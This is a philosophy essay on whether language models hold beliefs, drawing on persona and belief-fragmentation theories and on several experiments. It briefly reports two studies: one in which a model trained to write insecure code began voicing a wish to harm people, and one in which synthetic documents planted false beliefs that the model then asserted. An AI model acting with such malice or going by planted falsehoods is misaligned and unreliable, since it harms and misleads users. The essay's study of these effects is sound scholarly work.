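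Schwitzgebel includes conscious experiences, such as surprise and inner speech, in the pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief. An entity with no conscious experience could therefore be at best an in-between believer, however consistently it behaved. Because it may be unclear for a long time whether any AI system is conscious, he proposes the term "belief\*" for a state that has the right behavioural dispositions, plus the cognitive dispositions that can be defined through them. Belief\* is enough for predicting a model's answers in different contexts.

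Some philosophers object that a scientific account of belief should describe the mechanisms that produce it. Schwitzgebel replies that personality psychology doesn't require this. An extravert is someone with an extravert's dispositions, whatever the brain states behind them, and an alien with a very different brain could be equally extraverted. This is a good defence of how we use the word "belief". But a list of observed dispositions may be a poor guide to situations unlike any that researchers have tried, and knowing the mechanism could help.

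### Predicting words and knowing facts

Sceptics doubt that there is any belief behind the answers. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares a man named Bob with BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Both correctly answer that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob knows that a person asked the question, and he answers because he wants to inform her. BOT has no such purpose, and its underlying model only computes which words are likely to come next.

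The model completes "Twinkle twinkle" and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" the same way it completes a sentence about the country south of Rwanda. People distinguish between a fact about Africa, a line in a nursery rhyme and an event in a novel, but in each case the model is just generating a likely sequence of words. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and that confusing them is a category mistake. On this view, a model that affirms that the Earth moves and then denies it when answering as Aristotle has continued two kinds of text and has no belief for either answer to express.

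Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment to support the earlier reply that a system can track the world as a means of predicting words. Researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. From the model's activations, separate classifiers could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. In another version, the researchers left out of the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The model did equally well on those games, so it can't simply have memorised sequences.

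This is good evidence that predicting tokens can produce an internal representation of something other than tokens. It doesn't show that the model believes anything about the board. Goldstein and Levinstein would also want stable dispositions to act before saying that it does.

Shanahan has a different objection to attributing beliefs to simple chatbots. He sees no category mistake in saying that a whole system has beliefs, but he argues that a simple chatbot can't check its words against the world, as Bob could by looking at a map or asking someone. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he adds that he never meant to claim that such systems are *just* next-token predictors and so can't have beliefs. He is concerned with when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it originally belongs to situations where someone checks whether a pot is full of water and then acts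 on what they find.

As a system gains the ability to process images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot, he thinks the word needs fewer caveats. By this standard, a coding agent that runs a test, finds an error and changes its plan is a much better candidate than BOT. The disagreement with Goldstein and Levinstein is then fairly small, at least for agents with tools. (With colleagues, Shanahan has also suggested describing chatbots as playing roles, which allows talk of beliefs without taking it literally.)

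### Missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions. If they are right, a model's "yes" and "no" to the same question don't contradict each other, because neither states anything.

Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita says this because she thinks she sees an animal, but everyone else can tell that the object is a cricket bat. Intuitively, what she said is false, even though her listeners took her to mean the cricket bat. Her intention therefore helps determine what her words mean. The intention need not be explicit, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she said "bat".

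They argue that a language model has nothing that could play this role. It works on numbers that stand for tokens, and the same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so it can't know that its numbers stand for words. Training rewards it for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about correlations between tokens. They add that the model encodes "bat" the same way for the animal and the cricket bat.

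The point about "bat" is true only of the first step, before attention brings in information from earlier words. The list of numbers for "bat" will be different after a sentence about cricket than after one about caves. But if the model sees only "A bat is stuck in the window", nothing in the text settles which kind of bat it is, whereas Sita's own belief would settle it for her.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use inconsistent answers as evidence. If someone asks Sita how to get to New York University, she can word her answer in many ways while giving the same directions. A model at a temperature above 0 may pick tokens that lead to incompatible directions, and sensitivity to context couldn't explain the difference. This is a problem for anyone who treats every sampled answer as a statement of belief. But random sampling can produce incompatible answers from unchanged probabilities, so the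 inconsistency doesn't rule out a stable belief that helps to determine those probabilities.

Other philosophers deny that a speaker's own intentions have to fix what a name refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a student who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, her claim is false but still about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Perhaps models can borrow the reference of names from their training data in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name also requires an intention. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts that models lack the link to earlier speakers, but proposes the intentions behind a model's design as another source of meaning and truth.

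Belief does not require meaningful speech. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who reads French sentences aloud without knowing any French. The sentences may or may not mean anything when that person says them, but the person certainly has beliefs. So a model could have beliefs even if its outputs were meaningless, provided its other behaviour or its internal states supported them.

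Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that models could have beliefs only about tokens, which would rule this out. The Othello experiment may be evidence against their claim, but they could reply that an effect doesn't always represent its cause, so activations can carry information about a board without being about it. Herrmann and Levinstein's *use* condition partly answers this reply, because it requires the model to rely on the information in choosing its output. Experiments alone probably can't settle whether that reliance is enough to make the state *about* the board.

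### What the positions predict about a new prompt

Suppose a long conversation has led a model to assert that the Earth is flat, as happened in the tests by Sokol and colleagues. The user then asks for a program that calculates the shortest flight from Sydney to Santiago. The distance is about 11,300 km on a globe and about 25,700 km on the usual flat-Earth map, which has the North Pole at its centre.

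If the model still believes that the Earth is round and only said it was flat to please the user, the program it writes will probably treat the Earth as a sphere, because a working program is more useful. Its answers about time zones and satellites will probably do the same. If the session is a separate agent that now believes the Earth is flat, the program will probably use the flat map, and later answers in the session will probably fit that choice. The model's answers in other sessions would then be a poor guide to its answers in this one.

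On Herrmann and Levinstein's approach, the prediction depends on a measurement. If a tag that was reliable on plain questions still marks "The Earth is round" as true, and altering it has changed the model's calculations before, then the model should use the sphere. On Schwitzgebel's account, a robust believer\* would also use the sphere. But if the model is in between, we can't make a clear prediction from the word "belief", and the best guide is how the model behaved in the most similar situation.

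The sceptics can also predict that the program will use a sphere. Nearly all human-written programs for calculating flight distances do, so a sphere is the likely continuation. A correct program would therefore be weak evidence for an underlying belief, but a program based on the flat map would be evidence against the view that the model was only being polite.

A task with no stock solution would be a better test. An experimenter could describe an invented town, including which of its bridges is closed, and ask the model to plan deliveries after a role-play in which its character insists that the bridge is open. If the model has a single belief that the bridge is closed, its routes should avoid the bridge however the experimenter words the request. It is unclear what routes to expect if the model relies on common sequences of words, unless predicting the text involves keeping track of the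 bridge. Shanahan could accept that the model keeps track of it, and might be more willing to speak of belief if the model could also check the bridge through a camera. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept that every route was correct and still deny that the model had said anything about a bridge.

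## The view that different personas hold different beliefs

According to the persona account, a language model that says the Earth moves and then denies it while speaking as Aristotle is not contradicting itself, much as a novelist isn't when two of her characters disagree about astronomy. The account grew out of a point about training data in Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), which observed that a model learns from documents by many people with different beliefs and goals, which it never sees directly. Andreas argued that language models infer these beliefs and goals from the text, and that the inferred beliefs then shape what the models generate.

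Suppose 1 in 100 writers on astronomy in the training data is ancient, and ancient writers mention "celestial spheres" 50 times as often as modern ones. After that phrase appears, the probability that the writer is ancient rises from 1% to about 34%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to about 96%. A model that weighs clues this way will start to predict that the writer thinks the Earth stands still. Telling the model to answer as Aristotle has the same effect in one step.

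Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied this idea to chatbots in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They described a chatbot as playing a character, so that talking about its beliefs is like talking about Hamlet's.

This early version gave no character a special place. Marks and colleagues give one to the Assistant, because post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues between a user and the Assistant. They treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is, so they expect rewarding a certain reply to a request to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way. Context can then bring in a different character or change the model's picture of the Assistant.

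### Evidence that training selects a character

If this view is right, training a model in one narrow habit should also change beliefs that have no logical connection to it, and this sometimes happens. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. The bird names are connected to the number of states only through the kind of person who would use those names.

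In the best-known example, researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into its answers to simple programming requests, and the model also began to express a desire to harm people. When they kept the code the same but changed the requests to ask for security flaws explicitly, which made writing them no sign of malice, the broad change in character disappeared.

Training on declarative statements can have a similar effect. Another team trained a model on many paraphrases of "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never trained it on examples of Pangolin doing so.

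*The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds evidence from inside models. Researchers looked for patterns of activity that correspond to different characters in Llama 3.3 70B and two other open models. The 275 characters ranged from editor to jester to ghost, according to Anthropic's summary, *Assistant Axis*. The Assistant lay at one end of a main direction of variation, close to helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed the activity away from that end, the models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants. The same direction existed before post-training, which suggests that post-training selects a region of an existing space of characters. Emotional conversations could also move a model away from that region without any instruction to play a role.

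Marks and colleagues warn that this internal evidence may be biased. The representations that researchers can currently interpret may be mostly those that models reuse from pre-training, and new ones that post-training creates may be harder to detect. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains.

One of their experiments suggests that characters in the same model can influence each other. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was tossing a coin to decide between two requests. Heads meant an easy problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The next word belonged to the user, so the Assistant's preferences should have been irrelevant, but the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the experiment, the version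 of the model without post-training typically gave each outcome about 50%. If the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes for a user, its beliefs may affect other characters too, and two characters in one model would then be less independent than two people.

Some contradictions don't fit any character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its written reasoning, began its reply by calling the sum incorrect, and then apologised and called it correct. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely talk like this. Their best guess is that the model expects the Assistant both to be knowledgeable and to answer "no" to simple yes/no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare the model to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. If they are right, the conflict is within the model's picture of a single character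 rather than between personas.

### A choice that may not exist yet

A model might also affirm something without having settled on any character or belief. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. A person might pick a violin at the start and answer every question with it in mind. A model can claim to have thought of an object without having picked one. It only has to give answers that all fit at least one object, and name such an object when the user gives up. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

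They suggest that the model starts with many possible objects and narrows them down as the game goes on, and that it does the same with characters. A short conversation fits many possible speakers, who may disagree about a question that hasn't come up yet. If so, when a user asks about an obscure treaty, there may be no fact about which answer the character believes until the model gives one.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned this thought experiment into a real experiment in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They gave a model a numbered list of ten candidates and told it to choose one secretly. The candidates were numbers between 0 and 99 in one version and entities from various categories in the other. A second model then asked yes/no questions. After each answer, the experimenters copied the conversation and, in the copy only, asked the first model for the list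 number of its choice, so that its reports could not influence its later answers.

The table shows how often the reported choice changed from one turn to the next for models that did not write out reasoning first. The experimenters ran these models at temperature 0.

| Model | Numbers | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

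The reported choice changed at least once in at least 95% of games for every model in the table. Written reasoning didn't reliably help. With numbers, it raised DeepSeek's rate to 54% and lowered Claude's to 71%, although the experimenters could not set the temperature to 0 for some of the reasoning models.

Another model checked the games and found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence that a model has made a choice. DeepSeek, however, contradicted itself in 81% of its number games.

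Luo and colleagues interpret the results as a hidden choice that drifts, but the results fit at least as well with the claim that there was no choice. If a player has chosen nothing and answers by tossing a coin, a question that splits the remaining candidates evenly has a 50% chance of ruling out the one the player would have named. The rates of 11% to 43% are lower, but they don't show that the models were partly committed, because some questions rule out few candidates, and once only one is left there is nothing to change to. Claude's 100% is harder to explain by narrowing alone, since a player who keeps track of the answers should eventually stop changing. In that version, Claude probably failed to keep track or to understand the side question.

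As the argument predicts, asking the side question may create the choice, because a model that has chosen nothing must still name a number. A changing answer is good evidence that the model had no stable choice. An unchanging answer would not have shown that it had one, since at temperature 0 a model could favour the same candidate every time without having picked it earlier.

Luo and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B. Penalising changes in the probabilities of the ten candidates cut the rate of change in the reported choice from 37% to 14%, but every game still contained a contradiction. A different training objective reduced the share of games with contradictions from 100% to 14%, but the reported choice still changed on 32% of turns. Keeping a stable choice and giving consistent answers seem to be separate skills, at least in this model.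 None of the models in the study is recent, and newer ones may do better. Writing the choice into the context is a simple remedy for any model.

### Whose belief is it?

If a model does have a belief in a conversation, the persona account attributes it to a character, but philosophers have proposed several other candidates for the believer. Chalmers sets five conditions that the believer must meet. It must actually process what the user writes and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, really have the beliefs it appears to have, and be a single system.

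According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Chalmers rejects the model as the holder of beliefs. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. A piece of hardware is also unsuitable, because successive replies in one conversation may come from computers in New York, Texas and California, and a single processor may be handling many conversations at once.

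That leaves the instance, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance because the hardware can change. But some services switch models halfway through, for example from a standard model to one that reasons first. Chalmers counts this as one continuing believer, because the second model takes over the conversation so far. He calls the whole sequence a thread. (According to the announcement of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, he draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, whose characters have separate memories for work and home.)

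Beckmann and Butlin think the switch produces a second believer. Within a virtual instance, attention carries far more information from one token to the next than the visible text does. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. A different model would have to build its own links from the text. Such links could in principle carry an unspoken choice through a game of twenty questions, but results from Luo and colleagues suggest that the models they tested did not reliably do this.

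The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that no believer lasts through a conversation, because a transcript and similar weights connect one step of computation to the next too weakly. He calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* relates the opposing view to Derek Parfit's theory that overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits are what matters in survival. If each step belonged to a different believer, no model could contradict itself, since even the two halves of Claude's reply about 3 + 5 would belong to different believers. There would also be no lasting believer whose beliefs could help us predict the next sentence.

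Beckmann and Butlin add two views on which the believer is a persona. It could be one character in one conversation (the instance-persona view) or one character across all of a model's conversations (the model-persona view). They cite the experiment with insecure code as a reason to take personas seriously, because the character it produced was fairly coherent and appeared in many unrelated contexts. They don't choose between these two views and the virtual instance view, and they accept that there may be no single answer that is right for every purpose.

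The choice determines which pairs of opposite answers come from the same believer. In the table, "one" means a single believer gave both answers, so the conflict still needs explaining. "Two" means two believers disagree.

| Who has the belief | The Assistant answers "yes" to one user and "no" to another | The Assistant answers "yes", then Aristotle "no", in one conversation | A second model takes over and reverses the answer | The Assistant reverses its answer within one reply |
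|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One | One | Two | One |
| Virtual instance | Two | One | Two | One |
| Thread | Two | One | One | One |
| Persona in one conversation | Two | Two | Two | One |
| Persona across conversations | One | Two | Two | One |

"One" doesn't necessarily mean that the believer is confused, since pretence or new evidence may still explain the difference. But the contradiction in the last column remains in every row, so a case like Claude's about 3 + 5 needs another explanation whoever the believer is.

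Dividing a system into more believers reduces the contradictions within each one but also makes the theory less predictive. Goldstein and Lederman, whom Beckmann and Butlin discuss, therefore look for a believer whose behaviour follows from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs, without dividing the system too finely. One way to apply this standard is to check what information crosses a proposed boundary between believers. Suppose a user tells the Assistant that her train leaves at six, then asks a pirate character when she should leave home. If the pirate plans for a six o'clock train, the two characters share that belief, and a theory that gives each of them a separate set of beliefs has to explain why.

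### Teaching a model about its own mistakes

A more direct test is to give one character a false belief while making sure the model knows the truth. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained the open model Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 invented documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. For example, some described Qwen3 as wrongly believing that the enzyme carbonic anhydrase uses magnesium, when it uses zinc. None of the documents showed Qwen3 making the mistake.

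The researchers compared two hypotheses. If the model merely predicts what the Qwen3 character would say, it should assert the falsehood when it speaks as Qwen3 and tell the truth when it speaks as someone else. If the model is better described as being that character, with all of the model's knowledge, it should tell the truth under either name. The researchers varied the name through the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. They told the model in one prompt that it was Qwen3, in another that it was Claude, and in a third to role-play Qwen3 as well as it could. They also tested a longer Qwen3 prompt and no prompt at all.

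For each misconception, they asked 16 questions four times each. Half of the questions were about Qwen3's mistakes and half were about the chemistry itself. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10 for how strongly they expressed the false belief.

The model reported that Qwen3 had the misconception whatever the prompt. It also tended to assert the misconception itself, more often as Qwen3 than as Claude or without a prompt, and most often when asked to role-play Qwen3. In one reply as Qwen3, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, it denied that another enzyme needs lipoic acid and made up a chemical mechanism to explain why. The same model gave the correct chemistry as Claude.

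The persona account predicts this kind of result, but the effect was moderate and uneven. The model rarely adopted a misconception about hemoglobin, even when answering as Qwen3. It repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space when answering as Claude too. The effect was much weaker when the false belief could harm the user. For example, the model was less likely to claim that nickel carbonyl, a highly toxic compound, forms only at high temperatures. A pure predictor should have imitated a dangerous mistake as readily as a harmless one. The researchers suggest that the model may be better described as an actor with values of its own, though the harmful claims may also have been less plausible.

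They then put up to 30,000 tokens of the documents into the conversation instead of training on them. The model again reported that Qwen3 had the misconception, but it didn't adopt the misconception under any prompt. So a description of Qwen3's beliefs was not enough to change what the model asserted as Qwen3, although a description easily produces a convincing Aristotle. Perhaps post-training protects the default assistant from such descriptions. However, the researchers call their setup crude, because it is odd for a user to send many documents about the model and then ask a related question.

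In a further experiment, they taught the model facts from 2025 and that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. If the Qwen3 character had its own limited knowledge, it should decline to answer questions about 2025. Before the model had learned the facts, it declined between 36% and 56% of the time. After training, it declined 5% of the time as Qwen3, 2% as Claude, 17% when asked to role-play Qwen3, and never without a prompt. The Qwen3 character therefore seems to know most of what the model has learned.

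The researchers consider this a negative result overall, since they had thought a much stronger effect plausible. Even the effect they found may arise because the model treats "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act the part, much as it treats an explicit request to role-play. To test this, they propose training the identity into the weights and then testing the model without a system prompt. If the false belief persisted, it could not be explained by the model obeying the prompt.

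### Could anything count against the account?

A defender of the persona account can always invent another character to explain a change in a model's answers. If the model gives up a correct answer after a bad argument, perhaps it has switched to a gullible character, and if it changes back, perhaps it has switched to a stubborn one. If the account assigns a different character to every context, it is no more informative than a list of the model's responses in each context.

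A reader commenting on the post by Marks and colleagues made a similar complaint about its evidence. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if training on such code had left the model well-behaved, defenders of the account could have claimed that result as well. A co-author replied that the account predicts an increase in malice, not a high level of it. If malicious characters start with a weight of 0.1% and are ten times as likely as the average character to produce the training examples, their weight rises to about 1%. Malice is then more common but still rare, as it was in the actual experiments.

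This answers part of the objection. The author also argued that the training examples look more deliberate than ordinary carelessness, though the reader disagreed. But unless someone estimates the ratio in advance, the account predicts only the direction of the change, and even the direction depends on who we assume writes such code. The reader found the bird names harder to explain this way, because it is implausible that most people who use them are modern enthusiasts.

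The author added that finding no such effect would not have been strong evidence against the account. It can be reasonable to say this and still count the effect as strong evidence for the account, if the effect was surprising. Suppose the effect had a 20% chance under the account and a 2% chance under the alternatives. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the account should become 91% confident after seeing the effect, but should drop only to 45% after not seeing it. However, nobody wrote down those probabilities beforehand, so the reader asked for surprising predictions that people make before they know the outcome.

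Explaining context-dependent beliefs by different characters would first require limiting the number of characters. Suppose an experimenter asks 50 yes/no questions in each of 20 contexts, measuring 1,000 rates of "yes". Describing three characters with fixed answering habits would take 150 numbers for the habits and 40 for the characters' weights in the different contexts. If these 190 numbers reproduce the data and also predict the rates in a new context, the characters help explain the answers. If the fit requires 20 characters, as many as there are contexts, they merely relabel the contexts.

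Identifying the characters independently would be better still. An experimenter could record how a model answers as a 19th-century naturalist, then have a conversation with it full of archaic bird names, without mentioning any role. If the model shifts towards the naturalist persona, it should adopt his views on medicine and geography as well as his vocabulary. Its internal activity should also move towards the pattern for that character, and pushing the activity back should restore the model's usual answers to all these questions together.

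A reader of the post proposed a similar test with two invented characters, John and Sam. Both like the beach, but John also likes football and Renaissance art, while Sam likes basketball and Dutch art. If developers train a model on documents about both men and then train it to like the beach, the persona account predicts that it will also pick up the other tastes of one of them, and that which one will depend on how many documents describe each man. The experiment would work just as well with beliefs.

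Two persona-based explanations can fit the same answer but predict different answers to another question. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. Asking about the 2022 World Cup could help distinguish these possibilities, because Bob wouldn't know about it either, while Alice would have no reason to hide what she knows. This assumes that the topic doesn't itself make the model switch back to Alice.

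The same test applies to the exam answers that Llama 3.3 70B changed after a one-sentence argument. If the model had switched to a more gullible persona, it should also be easier to persuade on unrelated questions, and perhaps sound less confident. If only that one answer changes and the model otherwise behaves as before, a switch of persona doesn't help explain the change.

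## The view that one mind holds several separate belief states

A person can hold contradictory beliefs without playing a character. The philosopher David Lewis described his own case in *Logic for equivocators* (1982). He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the angle between the street and the railway would be at least 50 degrees, so the third would be false.

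In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan describes how Lewis might have behaved. When asked which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train. Wherever he is, he thinks that the street and the tracks run parallel, and he gets from one to the other by walking at right angles to both.

No single consistent set of beliefs explains all of this. If Lewis thinks the street and the tracks both run east–west, he should point across the tracks when he is on the train. If he thinks they both run north–south, he should point along the street when he is on it. If he thinks they run in different directions, he shouldn't treat them as parallel. He can't be unsure either, because then he would hesitate.

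We could instead attribute to Lewis one inconsistent set containing all three beliefs. But in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so this set would support pointing in any direction, even straight down, to indicate north. Egan argues that even without that rule, it is unclear how someone who believed a town had an impossible layout would act. He might choose directions at random or start studying unusual geometries. Lewis did neither. He always acted as if the town had an ordinary, possible layout, but which layout depended on where he was.

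Lewis concluded that his beliefs were fragmented, and wrote that the whole body of them "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another." Egan represents him as having two maps. The map that guides him on the street shows the street and the tracks both running east–west, while the one that guides him on the train shows both running north–south. Both maps show the street and tracks as parallel, so that belief guides him everywhere.

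Fragmentation also covers cases where nobody asserts a contradiction. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a storm cut the power to the house. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer. It would be odd to deny that the friend knew the computer needed electricity, but the friend didn't use that knowledge when making the decision.

Knowing someone's situation may not be enough to tell which fragment is guiding their behaviour. Robert Stalnaker, who developed the idea alongside Lewis, described a chess player who plays shrewdly but can't explain chess strategy. In Egan's version, the player gives his classmates sincere but terrible advice while playing an excellent game himself. A theory of fragments therefore has to specify which kinds of behaviour each fragment guides, as well as when.

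### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, represent an agent's separate belief states with an access table, which pairs each circumstance with the information available to the agent in it. In one of their examples, a witness to a crime confidently picks out men with beards from a line-up, but confidently produces a face without a beard when she works with a sketch artist. A second witness does the reverse.

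| Circumstance | Available to the first witness | Available to the second witness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a line-up | The man had a beard | The man had no beard |
| Helping to draw a sketch | The man had no beard | The man had a beard |

The sentence "She believes that he had a beard and also that he didn't" describes both witnesses equally well, but the police can't use it to predict what either will do next. They can predict this from the table, if we assume that both witnesses want to identify the right man.

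Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) gives a later version of the theory, in which the row for each circumstance $c$ contains a coherent set of credences $P_c$. In that circumstance, the agent should choose the action with the highest expected value according to $P_c$. An agent whose table has only one row is the perfectly coherent agent of standard decision theory. Unlike a response profile, an access table contains credences, which predict responses only when combined with what the agent wants, so one row can predict many different actions.

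An agent whose credences are coherent within each context can still be incoherent overall. Suppose Lewis's credence that Nassau Street runs east–west is 0.9 when he is on the street and 0.1 when he is by the railway tracks. On the street, he should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the street runs east–west. By the tracks, he should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If he buys both, he spends $1.80 for a certain return of $1. Someone who had found good evidence on the way could reasonably make the same two purchases, but Lewis learned nothing new about the street by walking to the tracks.

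Elga and Rayo's main reason for using several sets of credences is that nobody sees everything that follows from what they know. Most people know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, yet they take a while to answer when asked whether any English word ends in "mt". A single coherent set of credences can't represent this delay, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1.

We might try to relax the standard by requiring only that people respect *obvious* entailments, so that their credence in $B$ is at least as high as their credence in $A$ whenever $A$ obviously entails $B$. But a long proof is a chain of obvious steps. Writing $q$ for the person's credence, we get

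$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n),$$

so anyone who respects every step must be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise, however long the proof. With several rows, a person can respect each step while attending to it and still not have the conclusion available at the start.

Some apparent fragmentation may just be a reasonable response to a question. Egan imagines Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. He claims that both questions require the same information. Aronowitz (2023), in a review of *The Fragmented Mind*, disagrees, because the second question supplies the name. If Lucille remembers only that the name begins with G, she can still find "Gretl" plausible. One way to check is to ask her about a similar wrong name. If she rejects "Greta" as firmly as she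 accepts "Gretl", she must remember more than the first letter.

The same caution applies to a language model whenever a new context supplies evidence. The objection seems weaker in the witness's case, because neither the line-up nor the sketch artist gives her reason to think the man had a beard.

### Separate stores in memory

Elga and Rayo leave open what in the mind produces the pattern in the table. They borrow a comparison with customers who want their books quickly and don't care whether the seller keeps copies in a warehouse or prints them on demand. On this dispositional reading, having fragments just means being disposed to act in ways best explained by more than one body of information.

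In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) propose that fragments are separate stores in memory that the mind can consult independently. On their account, the mind removes contradictions within a store but not necessarily between stores, and new information normally changes only one store at a time. Several stores may hold copies of the same belief, and the beliefs with the most copies should be the hardest to change. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that these are beliefs about oneself, such as that one is a good person. If all beliefs instead formed one connected web, beliefs about logic and mathematics should be the hardest to change, because revising them would disturb the most other beliefs.

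Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw part of their evidence from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. The trainer then rings the bell without food in another room until the dog stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first room, it salivates at the bell again. Researchers have found this effect in humans too, and it can persist after as many as 160 trials of unlearning. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, the dog started a new store in the second room and the old one stayed unchanged.

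I don't find this example convincing evidence of contradictory beliefs. The dog could have a single consistent belief that the bell means food in the first room but not in the second, and nothing that happened in the second room shows this to be false. A better test would change something in the context that the subject knows to be irrelevant. Bendaña and Mandelbaum predict that such changes can produce different responses to the same stimulus.

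Their other main example is implicit bias. Training can reduce a person's measured bias, but the bias often returns after a short delay. This fits the theory if the training changed only the copy in use at the time and the later test drew on an unchanged one. The effect of the training may also just fade.

The two readings are similar. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between two stores that a person can consult only one at a time and a single store with only half its contents available, because they identify stores partly by their patterns of access. They also admit that they have no idea how to tell poorly organised information from a poor search.

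### Do fragments explain anything?

Norby suspects in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments only redescribes what needs explaining. One might propose a law that people act as if a belief is true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But if "active" just means "guiding behaviour", the law only means that people act as if something is true when they are disposed to act as if it is true. Psychologists can discover what makes a memory likely to guide behaviour, such as how recently the person retrieved it. Norby argues that we could then predict behaviour from those findings alone, and that positing fragments would add nothing.

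The weaker claim that anyone who believes something will act as if it is true in *some* circumstances doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance, because people also act this way on things they merely accept for the sake of a conversation. If someone says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat," you may carry on as if the tooth is gold, even though you know it isn't. A model that answers as Aristotle might likewise be accepting an assumption only during the role-play.

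Elga and Rayo can deny that you believe the tooth is gold, because they don't treat access in a single circumstance as enough for belief. They would attribute a belief only if the table predicts a large enough share of the dispositions that people associate with it. You wouldn't bet that the tooth is gold or tell the police that it is, so you don't meet this standard. But by the same standard, Lewis may be in between believing and not believing that Nassau Street runs east–west, because he acts as if it does in only some of the relevant circumstances. The table would still describe him accurately, but we could no longer say with confidence that he had contradictory beliefs.

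They answer the charge of triviality by requiring the circumstances in a table to be specific enough to capture most of the agent's rational dispositions, but broad enough to make the description systematic. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds that behaviour must meet certain conditions before we can attribute fragments. Some actions must be best explained by the agent taking the world to be a certain way, others by the agent not taking it to be that way, and a change of mind must not account for the difference. Someone who gave random directions everywhere would not meet these conditions.

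We can also use a row to predict behaviour beyond what led us to posit it. When Lewis points along the tracks to show which way is north, we can infer that he is using the north–south map and predict which side of the carriage he will choose to avoid the afternoon sun. If he chooses the other side, that is evidence against the explanation. Norby's trivial law gave no such prediction, because it covered only one belief at a time.

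His point about memory is harder to answer. Seeing "Sal_" may help someone recall the capital of Oregon, and a picture of an octopus may remind them of facts about octopuses but not about spiders, even if the same memory system holds both. If every memory has its own cues, beliefs needn't switch on and off in groups, and there may be no such thing as a "fragment".

An experiment could test this. Suppose a person learns two unrelated facts in the same setting, and in a new setting each fact guides her on half of the occasions. The two facts should guide her together on about half of the occasions if they belong to one fragment that switches on and off as a whole, but on only about a quarter if each depends on its own independent cues. Real cues overlap, so the result could well fall in between.

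In *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, Murez describes the general difficulty as a dilemma in which fragments risk either explaining little or being refuted by evidence. An account that predicts blocks takes the second risk, which I think is the better one to take.

### How many fragments, and how many minds

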